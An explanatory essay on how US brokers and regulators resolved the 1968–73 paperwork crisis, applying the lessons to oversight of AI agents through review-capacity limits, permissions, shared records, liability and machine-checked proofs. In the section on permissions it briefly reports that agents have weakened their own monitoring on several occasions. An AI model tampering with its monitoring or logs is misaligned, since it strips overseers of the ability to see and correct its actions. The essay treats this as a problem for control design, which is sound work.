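Until August 1968, a broker that had not received its shares could usually decide whether to order a buy-in. From August 2, the New York Stock Exchange required its members to close any contract still open 50 calendar days after the settlement date. In December it shortened the limit to 30 days for stocks and 40 for bonds. The limit for bonds also fell to 30 days in March 1971.

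A broker could avoid a buy-in by borrowing the shares from another firm, and the exchange published a directory of firms willing to lend. The buyer then received the shares, and the broker owed them to the lender instead.

The exchange also tried to prevent fails at the order stage. From September 1968, a broker could not sell shares that a customer claimed to own unless it had specific assurance that the customer would deliver them promptly. It had to refuse purchase orders from customers who would not accept and pay for a partial delivery.

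The first results were mixed. Between July and December 1968, the value of aged fails fell by 22 percent, but the value of newer fails rose by about 23 percent. Heavy trading may have caused the rise, or firms may have neglected newer fails to meet the deadline on older ones.

The next year's figures are more encouraging, with aged fails falling 79 percent between the end of 1968 and the end of 1969. Most aged fails at year-end would have come from trades made by the end of November. The exchange had only 9 percent fewer trades in October and November 1969 than in the same months of 1968, so less trading explains little of the drop. Better-trained clerks probably explain some of it, but the figures don't separate their effect from the deadline's.

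A buy-in was a weak penalty when prices were falling, as they were for most of 1969, because the replacement shares cost less than the contract price. It was also hardest on firms with inaccurate records because, as the SEC pointed out, a firm that couldn't rely on its list of open contracts did not know which ones to settle before the deadline.

### A charge that grew with age

The buy-in rule covered securities listed on the exchange, but most fails involved over-the-counter trades. So from December 1, 1968, the exchange made its members deduct part of the value of old fails when calculating their net capital. The SEC announced a similar change to its own capital rule in January 1969.

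A firm with $10 million of old fails might have owed these charges:

| Days outstanding | Fails ($ million) | Rate | Charge ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 49 | 4.0 | 10% | 0.4 |
| 50 to 59 | 3.0 | 20% | 0.6 |
| 60 or more | 3.0 | 30% | 0.9 |
| Total | 10.0 | | 1.9 |

Suppose the firm has debts of $100 million and had net capital of $6 million before the charge. Its net capital ratio was then 1,667 percent, within the 2,000 percent limit in force at the time. The charge reduces its net capital to $4.1 million and raises the ratio to 2,439 percent, which breaks the rule.

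If the firm does nothing for another 20 days, all $10 million will be in the oldest band, the charge will be $3 million, and the ratio will be 3,333 percent. If it instead settles the $3 million of fails that are 60 days old, the ratio will fall to exactly 2,000 percent. Settling $3 million from the youngest band would reduce it only to 2,273 percent. The firm therefore has good reason to start with the oldest fails, although these are often the hardest to resolve.

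The charge took no cash from the firm, so it mattered only if it brought the firm near the limit and the exchange enforced that limit. For a firm with the same debts and $50 million of net capital, the charge would have raised the ratio from 200 to 208 percent, and the firm could have ignored it.

The exchange also weakened the effect in May 1969, when it stopped deducting missing securities from firms' official capital. A firm then took a capital charge for shares it was late in delivering to another broker, but none for customers' shares it could not find. The exchange's 1971 rules corrected this by requiring firms to deduct the full value of missing securities they had not resolved within about 45 days, without offsetting them against unclaimed securities.

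### Limits on growth

In July 1971 the exchange also lowered the maximum ratio of debts to net capital from 20:1 to 15:1 and set restrictions that began well below it:

| Ratio | Consequence for the firm |
|---|---|
| Above 10:1 for 15 business days | It cannot expand, for example by opening branches |
| 12:1 | It must notify the exchange immediately |
| Above 12:1 for 15 consecutive business days | It must reduce its business until the ratio is back to 12:1 |
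| Above 15:1 | It is breaking the capital rule |

The exchange had already used 12:1 as a trigger for closer surveillance in 1970. Under the new rules, a firm knew in advance what would happen at each level, which left less room for negotiation when it got into trouble. According to the SEC, the calculations for expansion and contraction also counted any capital that contributors were due to withdraw within six months.

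These ratios measured whether a firm could pay its debts. Whether its clerks could keep up affected the ratios indirectly, through the deductions for old fails and missing securities. A firm with debts of $100 million and net capital of $11 million has a ratio of 9.1:1 and can open new branches. If it then has to deduct $1.9 million for old fails, its ratio rises to 11:1 and it has to stop expanding until it settles enough of them.

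The rules also addressed the withdrawals that had weakened firms in 1970. Contributors had to leave their capital in a firm for at least a year and give six months' notice before taking it out. They could not withdraw it if that would raise the ratio above 12:1. In that case, the firm had six months to find new capital or shrink, and if it still needed the contributor's money to stay within the 12:1 limit, it had to liquidate.

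The SEC acknowledged that a stricter capital rule could also discourage investment in brokerage firms. The exchange tried to make up for this by letting member firms sell shares to the public. Between March 1970 and the end of 1971, brokers made more than 20 such offerings, with a total market value of about $300 million. Shareholders could sell their shares to someone else, but they could not withdraw their money from the firm.

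### Insurance for customers

In December 1970 Congress passed the Securities Investor Protection Act, which created the Securities Investor Protection Corporation (SIPC) to protect customers of failed brokers. SIPC covered up to $50,000 per customer account, of which no more than $20,000 could be for cash. The industry had to provide at least $150 million at the start, and the US Treasury could provide up to $1 billion if that was not enough. By then the exchange's own trust fund was nearly exhausted.

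Insurance can make people less careful, because someone else will pay for part of their losses. Economists call this moral hazard. A customer with $30,000 of securities at a brokerage firm no longer had much reason to ask whether the firm was sound. The firm's managers also had less reason to fear losing customers. If a firm's contributions did not depend on how well it kept its records, careful firms helped pay for losses at careless ones.

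Some evidence of this predates the act. The SEC thought the exchanges' trust funds had helped make the industry and its supervisors complacent about capital. But it also blamed the capital rules' good record before 1969, so it is unclear how much the funds contributed.

The act probably made customers only slightly less vigilant, since they had never been able to learn much about a firm's condition. Partners and subordinated lenders knew more, and the act did not insure the capital they had put into the firm.

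Insurance through SIPC also let regulators close weak firms sooner. They had hesitated to do so partly because they could not be sure that anyone would pay the customers. The prospect of earlier closure should have made owners more careful.

Besides providing for insurance, Congress gave the SEC broader powers to make losses less likely, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Institutional Investors and the Paperwork Crisis*. These included the power to restrict what brokers did with their customers' money and securities.

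### Rule 15c3-3 and customers' money

At the end of 1968, exchange members held about $6.6 billion of customers' cash, compared with about $4.0 billion of their own capital. Customers had left some of this cash with their brokers between trades and could withdraw it at any time. The rest included payments for shares that had not arrived. Firms could use the cash to buy securities for themselves or to expand, so taking more orders could bring in money to open more branches. In its *Rule 15c3-3 2023 Supporting Statement* (2023), the SEC says that firms short of capital used customers' assets to keep operating when the market fell.

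The SEC (1972) restricted this practice in Rule 15c3-3, which took effect on January 15, 1973. A broker could still use customers' cash for certain customer services, such as lending to other customers who wanted to buy shares on credit, but it had to put the rest in a special bank account. In simplified form, if a firm owed its customers $50 million and had lent $38 million to other customers, it had to keep $12 million in the account. It could not spend that money on its own trading or on new branches.

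The rule required a broker to have possession or control of all securities its customers had fully paid for. The broker could use some of the securities they had bought on credit, for instance as collateral for its own borrowing. If a customer bought $10,000 of shares and borrowed $4,500 of that from the broker, the broker could use shares worth 140 percent of the loan, or $6,300, and had to keep the other $3,700 under its control.

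Brokers had to check every day that they held the securities they were supposed to have. If another broker had still not delivered a customer's shares after 30 days, the firm had to buy them in or obtain them another way. Shares at a transfer agent counted as under the firm's control for only 40 days. The SEC said its aims included motivating the industry to process trades faster and preventing firms from using customers' funds for unwarranted expansion.

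The special account is a more direct remedy than a capital charge because it protects customers' property even if the firm's owners are willing to risk their own. It also makes a failed firm easier to liquidate, since the money in the account belongs to customers. But it depends on accurate records, because a firm that does not know what it owes its customers cannot calculate how much to deposit.

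The SEC first proposed the rule in November 1971 and revised it twice before adopting it. Brokers that did not hold customers' money or securities could qualify for exemptions, because the calculations would have been a heavy burden for small firms. Larger firms originally had to calculate the required deposit weekly. The rule is still in force, and Sidley's *SEC Amends Rule 15c3-3 to Require Daily Reserve Computations for Certain Broker-Dealers* (2025) describes an amendment that makes some of these firms calculate it daily.

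### Tying AI agents to review capacity

A company that uses AI agents also gets the benefit first. It can use code or send letters the same day an agent writes them, while a mistake may appear months later and harm somebody else. The brokerage rules suggest several ways to change that.

The closest equivalent to the capital thresholds would let a company add agents only if it had shown that it could check their work. The ratio would be the work that needs review divided by the company's tested review capacity. Suppose a team can properly review 80 changes a day. A rule might forbid new agents when 64 changes a day need review and require the team to cut back at 76. These limits are invented, but they should be below 80 to keep delays short. In the simple queueing model, the average change spends about a sixteenth of a day in review at 64 changes a day and a quarter of a day at 76.

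Somebody would have to measure the 80, preferably by planting errors rather than counting approvals. A company could also make its ratio look better by classifying risky work as trivial, much as some brokers improved their capital by selling their furniture to affiliates, so an outside auditor would need to check a sample of the work the company said did not need review.

Supporters of such a rule could argue that it allows growth and rewards companies that train more reviewers. Opponents could reply that it would hold back useful, low-risk work and favor large companies, which can afford more staff. The first objection is strong if every item counts equally, but weaker if the rule applies only to actions such as payments and deletions. The burden on small companies is harder to avoid, although the exemptions in the SEC's Rule 15c3-3 show one way to reduce it.

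Penalizing a team for old unreviewed work is riskier. A company could, for example, cut a team's allowance of agent time by 10 percent when changes had waited a week and by 30 percent when they had waited a month. But a reviewer can avoid this penalty by clicking "approve", whereas a broker could usually avoid the charge on old fails only by getting the shares to the buyer. The penalty would therefore encourage reviewers to approve changes without properly checking them, unless the company also penalized the team for faults that auditors later found in approved work.

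An equivalent of the buy-in would avoid part of this problem. If a change had waited too long, the company would have to withdraw it or pay an independent reviewer to examine it. That reviewer would also need a reason to be careful, but would not gain from clearing the team's backlog.

### Liability for companies that use agents

Liability would make a company pay for the harm its agents cause to others. Suppose it costs $50 to review a change, and 1 percent of changes contain a fault that would cost outsiders $10,000. If reviewers catch 80 percent of these faults, each review prevents an average of $80 of harm. The review is worth doing, but a company that pays for none of the harm saves $50 by skipping it.

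If the company always had to pay, spending $50 on review would save it $80. If only half of the victims could prove their claims, the review would save it only $40, and skipping it would again be cheaper. Proof is likely to be difficult when only the company being sued has a detailed record of what an agent did. Liability also has little effect on a company that could not pay a large claim, which is a reason to require capital or insurance as well. The insurer would then need to charge companies more if their review was poor, because insurance could otherwise make them less careful.

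Recent laws deal with parts of this problem. California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm or argue that it was unforeseeable.

The European Union revised its Product Liability Directive in 2024 to cover software, including AI. The new rules apply to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. They make manufacturers liable for defective products even if nobody proves negligence, but they generally do not apply to a company that only uses someone else's agent. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that a developer's or user's fault had caused harm. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

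None of these measures limits the use of agents according to how much work people can review, and neither does the human oversight requirement in the EU's AI Act.

The main argument for holding a company liable for the agents it uses is that the company decides what they may do and how closely to check them. The main argument against is that the company often cannot inspect the model or predict its failures, so it may pay for the developer's mistakes. Both arguments have merit, and courts could divide the cost between the company and the developer. But the company is mostly responsible for a backlog of unreviewed work, because it can see the backlog and stop adding to it.

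## How settlement was redesigned

Buy-in rules and capital charges gave brokers a reason to deliver on time, but clerks still had to take each certificate out of the cage, count it and send it to another firm. The longest-lasting reforms reduced the number of certificates clerks had to move. Clearing corporations offset more of the brokers' trades against one another, and a central depository completed many of the remaining deliveries by changing entries in its books.

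### Netting

Suppose broker A owes B 100 shares of a company, B owes C 100, and C owes A 60. If each broker makes its own delivery, the clerks send out 260 shares and check in 260. Netting starts by comparing what each broker owes with what the others owe it:

| Broker | Shares it owes | Shares others owe it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | Delivers 40 |
| B | 100 | 100 | Does nothing |
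| C | 60 | 100 | Receives 40 |

A sends 40 shares to C, which completes all three trades. Netting also shortens chains of fails. If A does not have the shares, C still does not receive its 40, but B no longer has to record one fail from A and another to C.

The brokers still pay the prices they agreed on. If A sold to B at $50, B sold to C at $52 and C sold to A at $51, then C pays $2,140, A receives $1,940 and B receives its profit of $200.

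With netting, n brokers trading one security need at most n − 1 deliveries, because each delivery can bring at least one broker's balance to zero and the last one brings two to zero. Fifty brokers could settle 1,000 trades in the same stock with at most 49 deliveries. Netting therefore saves the most work on the busiest days.

Before the crisis, the New York Stock Exchange's clearing corporation netted each day's matched trades in listed shares. The exchange then extended clearing to work that had been causing trouble, starting in July 1968 with periodic netting of old fails in listed shares. That September it told members who traded over the counter in the New York area to use a clearing corporation for those trades. In May 1970 it extended clearing to corporate bonds.

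In April 1970, American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T) issued warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, as part of a $1.5 billion financing. According to the exchange, special clearing procedures reduced the number of warrants that brokers had to deliver from nearly 22 million to less than 6 million. Clerical work may have fallen by a smaller or larger proportion, since a single delivery could cover ten warrants or ten thousand.

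### Keeping the certificates in one vault

Each net delivery still required a certificate. Immobilization removed that requirement by keeping certificates in one vault and changing ownership by bookkeeping entry. Brokers deposited their certificates with the exchange's Central Certificate Service, which had the transfer agents register the shares in the name of Cede & Co., a nominee for the real owners. If A had 5,000 shares on deposit and sold 300 to B, the service subtracted 300 from A's account and added 300 to B's, while the company's list of shareholders still showed Cede.

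For such a trade, nobody had to check endorsements, split a large certificate or wait for a new one. A late transfer could not cause the dividend to go to the previous holder, because the company paid Cede regardless of who had bought or sold the shares. The system also allowed two checks. The transfer agent's total for Cede had to equal the sum of all the accounts at the depository, and each broker could compare its account with its own stock record.

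The exchange had tested the idea long before the crisis, beginning a trial in 1961 with three banks, 31 firms and 15 securities, according to *Securities Depositories Go Way Back* (1999), a history of the US depository. By early 1962 the firms had delivered 14 million shares to one another without moving a certificate. But a permanent service needed changes to state commercial law so that a bookkeeping entry would legally transfer ownership. The campaign for these changes began in 1962, and the last state did not agree until 1970.

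DTCC dates the first deposits to 1966, but brokers could not deliver shares through the service until June 21, 1968, nine days after the weekly closings began. At first the service handled the shares of only four companies. By the end of 1968 it covered 535 listed issues, about 43 percent of the total.

In February 1969 the exchange told Congress that the service would be fully operational within weeks. It later conceded that the service had not worked for all eligible companies until August and had not played a major role until 1970. The trouble came partly from the new system. Brokers also held back certificates because they needed them for deliveries to banks, which did not belong to the service, or had not yet adapted their own procedures.

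Use of the system grew quickly once it worked. Members made 65 percent of eligible deliveries by bookkeeping entry in January 1970 and more than 75 percent by the end of the year. They delivered over 1.6 billion shares this way that year.

The 75 percent counts only what was "eligible", and *BASIC Interindustry Teamwork* (Bevis, 1974) gives figures that show how much this leaves out. Herman Bevis, a retired accountant, ran the Banking and Securities Industry Committee (BASIC), which the exchanges, the NASD and the large New York banks had set up in March 1970 to fix the paperwork problem together. In January 1971 its staff examined about 60,000 delivery records at banks and brokers. They concluded that bringing all the city's banks and brokers into the service would more than double the number of bookkeeping deliveries, to about half of all movements of the securities they studied. The service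 must therefore have been handling less than a quarter of these movements at the time. Its 553 million shares on deposit were also less than a quarter of the 2.4 billion that BASIC estimated New York brokers held.

### Fails in October 1968 and April 1971

By the spring of 1971, trading was as heavy as in the worst year of the crisis. The exchange's monthly statistics include two months with nearly the same number of trades a day:

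| | October 1968 | April 1971 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trades per day | 45,700 | 44,200 | −3% |
| Trades in the month | 823,000 | 929,000 | +13% |
| Shares traded per day (million) | 15.1 | 19.1 | +27% |
| Total fails ($ billion) | 3.36 | 1.80 | −46% |
| Aged fails ($ million) | 586 | 74 | −87% |

The daily figures understate the improvement because the markets were closed one day a week in October 1968 but open all week in April 1971.

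Total fails had dropped to $1.84 billion by the end of 1969, before the Central Certificate Service played a major role. Nearly all of the decline shown in the table, and most of the decline in aged fails, had happened by then. The exchange nevertheless called the service's expansion perhaps the most important single factor in helping firms cope.

The 1970 figures better show what the depository contributed. In October 1969 members made 36,400 trades a day and finished the month with fails of $1.87 billion. In September 1970 they made 36,900 trades a day, but fails were only $0.90 billion. Trading had been light the month before in both cases. Lower share prices may explain some of the difference, because the exchange measured fails in dollars, but prices had not fallen by half.

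There were many other causes. Clerks had become more experienced, mandatory buy-ins and capital charges had made old fails expensive, and some of the worst-run firms had disappeared. In October 1968 the back offices were still processing trades from the spring and summer. Over-the-counter trading is harder to account for because the exchange's trade counts exclude it. Even in 1971, over-the-counter and regional markets produced nearly 55 percent of all fails.

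Larger orders help explain how firms handled 27 percent more shares a day, but they do not explain the drop in fails shown in the table, because the number of trades a day was about the same.

Training, deadlines and lighter trading probably cleared most of the backlog in 1969. The depository mainly helped prevent another one. In April 1971 members made 14 percent more trades a day than in December 1969, and their total fails were slightly lower.

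### Common numbers and forms

Computers at different firms could exchange records only if they used the same name for the same security. But firms might abbreviate a company's name differently, and a company could have several kinds of shares and bonds. The American Bankers Association set up the Committee on Uniform Security Identification Procedures (CUSIP) in 1964 to give each security a standard number.

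A CUSIP number has nine characters. The first six identify the issuer and the next two identify the security. The last is a check digit that a computer calculates from the other eight, so if a clerk mistypes a character, the check digit usually won't match and the computer can reject the entry. An issuer's common and preferred shares also have different numbers, which makes it easier to catch the error when a clerk enters common shares for the owner and preferred shares for the location.

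The first firms to adopt the numbers gained little until others did the same. In July 1970 BASIC proposed deadlines for putting the numbers on trade-processing documents, but withdrew the deadlines in October. The industry had to phase the numbers in, so they can't have contributed much to the improvement by April 1971.

BASIC met the same resistance over paper forms. In December 1971, Bevis told the committee that if banks and brokers could vote on its four standard forms, at least 90 percent would probably reject them, each objecting to some detail. The committee recommended making the forms compulsory anyway. Two weeks after the first deadline in September 1972, a large transfer agent found that only 70 percent of banks and brokers were using the form it was supposed to receive.

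### The rejected designs

Consultants produced several large studies of the paperwork problem in 1969 and 1970. North American Rockwell, working for the American Stock Exchange, recommended moving certificates out of circulation and into depositories. The accounting firm Lybrand, Ross Bros. & Montgomery also thought a central depository would largely solve one of the industry's main problems. The Rand Corporation compared several ways of completing trades.

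Depositories had wide support, but some people considered them only a temporary measure, and others wanted to keep moving certificates and have machines read them.

A machine-readable certificate, either a punched card or one printed with characters a scanner could recognize, would have preserved the existing system while saving clerks much of the counting and sorting. In December 1970 Bevis advised BASIC to drop the project because it would take too long. Scanners cheap enough for most brokers were probably at least three years away, and punched cards would take longer. Firms would also have to handle old and new certificates side by side. Bevis expected depositories to immobilize a large share of the circulating certificates within a year or two of either system's introduction, so the expensive new machines would have few certificates to process.

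Abolishing the certificate seemed more radical, but its supporters thought it more logical. Frank Zarb argued in March 1971 that the industry could put the necessary system in motion within three years, and called the depository "yesterday's answer". In September 1971, Eli Weinberg of Lybrand testified that depositories would probably never handle much more than half of all transactions, and that his firm now favored eliminating certificates. Some supporters wanted a computer network to connect brokers, banks and transfer agents, so that a trade would update the ownership records directly.

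BASIC left this open as a long-term goal. It objected that possession of a certificate still served to identify the owner and transfer ownership, and nobody had built a national replacement. Many state laws also assumed that certificates existed. Bevis warned that abolishing them immediately would cause "the biggest dislocation since Humpty Dumpty fell off the wall".

The First National Bank of Boston proposed that each company's transfer agent keep its own depository. This would have put the accounts beside the official list of shareholders, but every broker and bank would have had to deal with many depositories. For illustration, if 300 brokers and banks each had to connect to 50 transfer agents, there would be 15,000 connections. If they all connected to one central depository instead, there would be 350. The proposal also did not resolve how a buyer's payment would change hands at the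 same moment as the shares.

The consulting firm Arthur D. Little suggested one depository for brokers, another for banks, and a third organization to hold the certificates. This arrangement would have avoided some arguments between the two industries. BASIC feared that it would duplicate equipment and complicate deliveries between brokers and banks, and these deliveries were a large part of the problem.

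### Why a central depository won

The Central Certificate Service already existed, so the industry could expand it instead of building a new system. Brokers could keep most of their procedures, and customers who wanted certificates could still have them. If Congress or the states later abolished certificates, the depository's accounts would be ready to replace them.

BASIC also had evidence that the approach worked. Germany had run securities depositories under a formal law since 1937, and France since 1941. Bevis visited both countries and reported a rough estimate that depository charges were a quarter to a third of the cost of making the same deliveries by hand.

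In 1971 BASIC's staff examined 6,151 canceled certificates and used the stamps and endorsements to work out who had handled each one. The certificates had made 22,796 trips, almost four each. If all the country's banks and brokers had used depositories, 74 percent of those trips would have been unnecessary, leaving about one per certificate.

This does not prove Weinberg wrong. The 74 percent depended on everyone taking part, which Weinberg doubted would happen, and Bevis, who described the plan's success, had also promoted it. BASIC's strongest argument was about timing. The abolitionists may have had the better final design, but the industry needed relief while it was still moving paper, and a depository could eliminate many deliveries before everybody had joined.

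### Bringing in the banks

New York banks held securities worth an estimated $100 billion or more, and at first most bankers disliked the idea of handing the certificates over to the depository. Many states required banks to keep custody of securities they managed for others. The banks also wanted to know what would happen if the depository accepted a forged certificate, pledged the same shares twice or suffered a fire.

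Partial participation in the Central Certificate Service could be expensive. When the banks began receiving shares through it in 1970, they withdrew all the certificates, and they estimated that this cost two to four times as much as receiving them by hand. They would save money only when they left shares on deposit and could deliver them to the next buyer by bookkeeping entry.

In a 61-page review of the service's procedures, BASIC's staff judged the safeguards equal to those of any large financial institution they knew. But the banks also wanted a share of control. In September 1971 the exchanges, the NASD and the banks completed an agreement to turn the service into a separate company, which its users would own and run at cost.

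State laws were again an obstacle, because they allowed only an exchange or a similar association to own a depository. An early draft of the amendment would have let a single bank or broker own one. Critics pointed out that a dishonest owner could cause enormous losses, so BASIC's lawyers capped ownership at 20 percent for any owner other than an exchange or securities association. By the end of 1973, 31 states had adopted the amendment, and 16 had changed the laws that prevented banks from depositing securities they managed for others.

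### The Depository Trust Company and national clearing

The Central Certificate Service became the Depository Trust Company (DTC) on May 11, 1973. DTC was chartered as a trust company under New York banking law and belonged to the Federal Reserve System. In October 1975 the exchange sold about 39 percent of DTC's stock to other users. By the end of the decade, 55 organizations owned shares in DTC, including 28 brokers and 22 banks.

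BASIC had hoped to build the national system without a new federal law. Bevis expected several regional depositories to connect with one another because their users would save money. When Senator Harrison Williams asked at a 1971 hearing who would be in overall charge, Bevis replied that no single body would be. Bevis had a point that this approach would be faster, but the crisis had already shown the danger of having no regulator who could follow a certificate along its whole route.

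The Securities Acts Amendments, which became law in June 1975, made the SEC the main regulator of depositories and gave the Federal Reserve part of the authority over DTC. They also required the SEC to promote a national system for clearing and settling trades, and brought transfer agents under federal regulation.

In 1977, the clearing corporations of the two New York exchanges and the NASD combined to form the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC). They and DTC had already introduced continuous net settlement, which carries undelivered balances forward. If a broker fails to deliver 40 shares due on Monday and is due to receive 30 shares of the same stock on Tuesday, it then owes only 10. Under the older method, clerks had to track the undelivered 40 shares separately.

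Trades by large institutions needed a different remedy. In June 1970 BASIC found that banks were rejecting 16 to 25 percent of the deliveries they were supposed to pay for on their customers' behalf. The exchanges made rules in 1971 to speed up the instructions to the banks, but BASIC saw little improvement in the next few months. Its staff traced 27 rejected deliveries and blamed brokers for 12, customers for 9 and banks for 6, so no one group could have solved the problem by being more careful.

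In 1973 DTC introduced the Institutional Delivery system, which connected the broker, the investment manager and the bank electronically, so they could work from the same trade details instead of waiting for separate messages. The system became compulsory for most institutional trades in January 1983.

As the number of manual steps fell, the markets could shorten the settlement period. They reduced it from five business days to three in 1995, two in 2017 and one in May 2024. At a steady 100,000 trades a day, about 500,000 trades are unsettled at any time under five-day settlement, compared with about 100,000 under one-day settlement. Having fewer unsettled trades reduces exposure if a broker fails, but the shorter period gives firms much less time to correct a mistake.

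### The risk of relying on one institution

Before the depository, each broker ran its own cage and could lose control of it. If 100 firms each have an independent 1 percent chance of a serious breakdown each year, an average of one firm breaks down a year. If they all depend on a depository with a 0.1 percent chance of a breakdown each year, the average number of affected firms is only a tenth as high, but any breakdown at the depository affects all 100 at once.

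With these invented figures, the depository does better than the old system on average but worse in the worst case. The figures also make the old system look safer than it was, because fails spread between firms and breakdowns were not independent.

Netting creates a different kind of concentration, because in continuous net settlement the clearing corporation stands between buyers and sellers. If A fails before delivering its 40 shares, the clearing corporation has to buy them for C, and it loses $400 if the price has risen by $10 a share. The loss on one small trade is trivial, but a large broker may owe millions of shares in hundreds of companies, and it is most likely to fail when prices are moving sharply. A clearing corporation collects money from its members in advance to cover such losses. If that money is not enough, careful members may have to cover the rest of a careless member's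 losses.

Owning the depository gives its users a reason to oversee it, and the 20 percent limit was meant to keep any one bank or broker from controlling it. But the users also pay its fees, so they may not want to spend as much on protection as the public would. The SEC and the Federal Reserve have to consider people who own no shares in the depository but would be harmed if it stopped working.

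Bevis's plan for several regional depositories might have left the country with alternatives, although BASIC had chosen it mainly to avoid regional rivalry and delay. By the end of 1979, DTC was connected to depositories in Chicago, Boston, San Francisco and Philadelphia. DTC and NSCC now belong to DTCC, which settles most US share trades. A second complete system would cost more, and netting would benefit traders less if they split their trades between two clearing corporations.

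When the Central Certificate Service had trouble in 1969, brokers could still deliver certificates by hand. They now have too few clerks and certificates to do that on a useful scale, so the depository needs duplicate records, spare computers and a tested way of switching to them.

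## How the review of AI agents is being redesigned

Netting and the central depository let brokers settle more trades with fewer deliveries. Companies that use AI agents are looking for similar ways to review more work with less human effort. They can narrow what an agent can do without permission, keep records that computers can match, have a program check the work against a precise rule, or hand the review to another AI system. All of these reduce how much people have to judge for each item, but they also create new things for people to check.

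### Permissions and reversible actions

If an agent can do everything its user can do, somebody has to either watch every step or trust it. Narrower permissions make many steps harmless. The agent that repairs a company's billing software could work on a copy of the code, with no access to the live system or customers' card numbers. Nobody would have to approve its edits one by one, because none would affect a customer until a person put the finished change into use.

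Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, propose a general design for such limits. Developers write a specification that lists the agents, the tools and data they may use, and the points where work must stop for a human decision. Luo and Leon-Garcia call the permitted range the "behavioral envelope". Separate software sits between the agents and their tools, enforces the envelope and records what happens, so the limits hold even if an agent misjudges what it may do. Their prototype of selected parts shows that the mechanism can run, but not how many approvals it would save.

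The saving could be large. These are invented figures for a billing agent that takes 200 actions a day:

| Action | Number a day | Arrangement | Requests to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading code and records | 120 | Allowed, with card numbers hidden | 0 |
| Editing and testing a copy of the code | 50 | Allowed | 0 |
| Writing to customers | 20 | Held as drafts until a person releases the batch | 1 |
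| Deleting files | 6 | Allowed, because the files stay recoverable for 30 days | 0 |
| Paying refunds | 4 | A person approves each one | 4 |

The agent now interrupts someone 5 times a day instead of 200. But whoever releases the 20 letters still has to read them all, which takes about as long in a batch as one at a time. The saving in judgment comes from the agent's reading, editing and deleting.

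Making deletions reversible helps only if somebody notices a mistake in time. If the accounts staff wouldn't notice a missing file until the end of the quarter, a 30-day recovery period may be too short. Undoing an action also gets harder as other work builds on it, just as brokerage clerks could rarely trace a misdirected certificate after it had changed hands several times. An agent can't take back a confidential file it has sent to a stranger, so the company can delay actions like this instead, for example by holding outgoing messages for an hour.

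Limits on single actions can also miss dangerous combinations. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be harmless, but together they can cause a leak. One remedy is to block an agent from sending messages outside the company once it has opened confidential data. Rules like this make agents less useful, and a user whose agent keeps stopping can easily get around them by granting every permission it asks for. Agents have weakened their own monitoring on several occasions, so they must not be able to alter the software that enforces the limits and keeps the log.

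### Records that cross company boundaries

A company that runs all the agents in a system can read all their logs. Reid and colleagues contrast such a system with environments where several organizations deploy agents under agreed rules, and with the open internet, where no central authority governs agents and they may deal with strangers.

A retailer's purchasing agent might order chairs from a manufacturer's sales agent, which books trucks through a haulage firm's agent. If the retailer wanted 1,000 chairs and 10,000 arrive, each agent's log could still show that it acted properly on a message it received. To find the mistake, someone has to know which entries in the three logs belong to the same order, which agent made each entry, and who authorized the action. A common record would include an order number, an identifier for each agent, the organization responsible for it, and the permission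 it was using.

Common identifiers would also let computers do most of the comparing, so people would have to investigate only the mismatches, as the brokers' clerks did. If the retailer and the manufacturer exchanged 5,000 orders a month and 6 percent failed to match, the rate Rand found for share trades, people would have to investigate 300. Comparing the two records catches only errors that make them differ. If the purchasing agent ordered 10,000 chairs by mistake, both records would show 10,000 and the comparison would miss the error.

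Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the gaps in the infrastructure their proposed controls depend on. Agents are harder to number than securities because a share remains the same for decades, while a company can start a thousand copies of an agent for an hour, give them new instructions and replace the underlying model the next day. An identifier for each run, linked to the responsible organization, would probably be more useful than a permanent number for "the agent". It would also need a digital signature to prevent forgery, although a signature proves only that someone with the right key sent the message.

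Adoption may be slow, because identifiers are of little use to a company until its trading partners use them too. The securities industry had the same trouble with CUSIP numbers. Companies also have reason to keep detailed logs private, since the logs can reveal prices and customers. They could share only order numbers and times by default and disclose the rest in a dispute.

### The Riemann hypothesis and its 17 million lines

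Matching records can show that two parties agree, but for some kinds of work a computer can establish that the result is correct. In Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, an author breaks an argument into steps so small that a program called a proof checker can test each one against fixed rules of logic. The checker rejects the proof if any step fails, so nobody needs to trust the author.

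In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Kleppmann (2025) argued that machine-checked proof suits AI systems particularly well. It doesn't matter if a language model produces nonsense while searching for a proof, because the checker will reject it and the model will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it.

Mathematics provided a spectacular test. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, and it came as 17 million lines of Lean. A person who read one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to get through it. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers needed about one day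 to check it. They answered four questions:

| Question | How the volunteers answered it |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement express the Riemann hypothesis? | Experts had vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| Is this the statement that the code proves? | Two independent programs compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement |
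| Is every step valid? | Several checkers, by different programmers and in different languages, accepted the exported proof |

Only the question about the formal statement required mathematical judgment, and experts had dealt with it before the proof appeared. The statement is also much shorter than the proof.

The other checks blocked ways a worthless proof might pass. A dishonest or careless author could assume the conclusion by adding an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independently written checker accepted the full proof in less than 28 minutes. The volunteers ran the checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

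Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a product of the company whose model had found the proof. The verdict did not depend on Claude's opinion, though, because Claude Code only operated the checkers, and many other people could run them and get the same answer. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

The formal statement of a theorem is still the easiest place to make a mistake. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are declared as natural numbers, which cannot be negative. An author who forgets this can prove a different theorem from the one they meant, and every proof checker will accept it. Many experts will look for such mistakes in the statement of a famous conjecture, but the specification for a company's own software may have had only two readers.

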